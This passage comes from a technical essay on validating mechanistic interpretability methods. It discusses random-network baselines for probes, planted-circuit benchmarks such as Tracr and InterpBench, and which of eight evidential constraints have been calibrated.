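Probes can succeed on random networks because the words themselves carry information, and much of it survives a pass through random layers. In the geography task, the initial word representations accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this figure to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. Someone who compared the probe's results only with guessing would have attributed all of the explained variation to the trained layers.

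The choice of random copy determines what the test can show. Randomizing only the later layers, as in the geography task, isolates what those layers add. One can also keep the trained network and rotate the activity at one layer, to test whether individual neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary directions.

Readability needs this kind of control too, because Heap and colleagues found apparently readable SAE features in random transformers. A researcher could train SAEs on the random copies and check whether the trained network's features are more readable, though this takes far more compute than rerunning a probe.

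An explanation that passes the test is less likely to be a false positive, but more than one competing explanation can pass. Both minimal explanations of the four-neuron XOR network would pass, because few random networks would compute XOR.

### Constraints without a fair test

Planted mechanisms are cleaner than learned ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and that each runs only one algorithm, but argue that a method that fails on such easy cases will not succeed on leading language models. Their argument is reasonable for most failures, but they also found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right answer. The small gradients could explain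 why EAP did badly, and that explanation would not apply to an ordinary model.

Of the eight constraints, prediction of interventions has been calibrated most thoroughly. Agreement with the weights has been calibrated to some extent, on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers expected to know in advance. Artificial data with known features exist for stability, but no systematic test has checked whether the circuits that repeated searches agree on are the planted ones. Reuse has had one positive control, in which the transfer test distinguished two rules that small transformers had learned. InterpBench can't provide another, because testing reuse across tasks requires a network that performs several. Gupta and colleagues suggest planting many circuits in one model.

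Nobody appears to have calibrated recurrence in other networks or training history against a planted mechanism. Planting is poorly suited to both because they rely on what ordinary training tends to produce, which planting bypasses. A Tracr transformer has no training history. An InterpBench transformer has one, but it shows the formation of a circuit that the training objective was designed to produce. The number of networks that share a planted mechanism depends on how many the researcher decided to make.

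The readability constraint has been checked for false alarms, but not for the opposite error of rejecting a true mechanism because people can't read it. Every planted mechanism described here began as a program or diagram that people could follow, so a preference for readable explanations could never exclude the right answer. A fairer test would plant randomly generated programs, including some that nobody could summarize in a sentence, and count how often this preference would rule them out.
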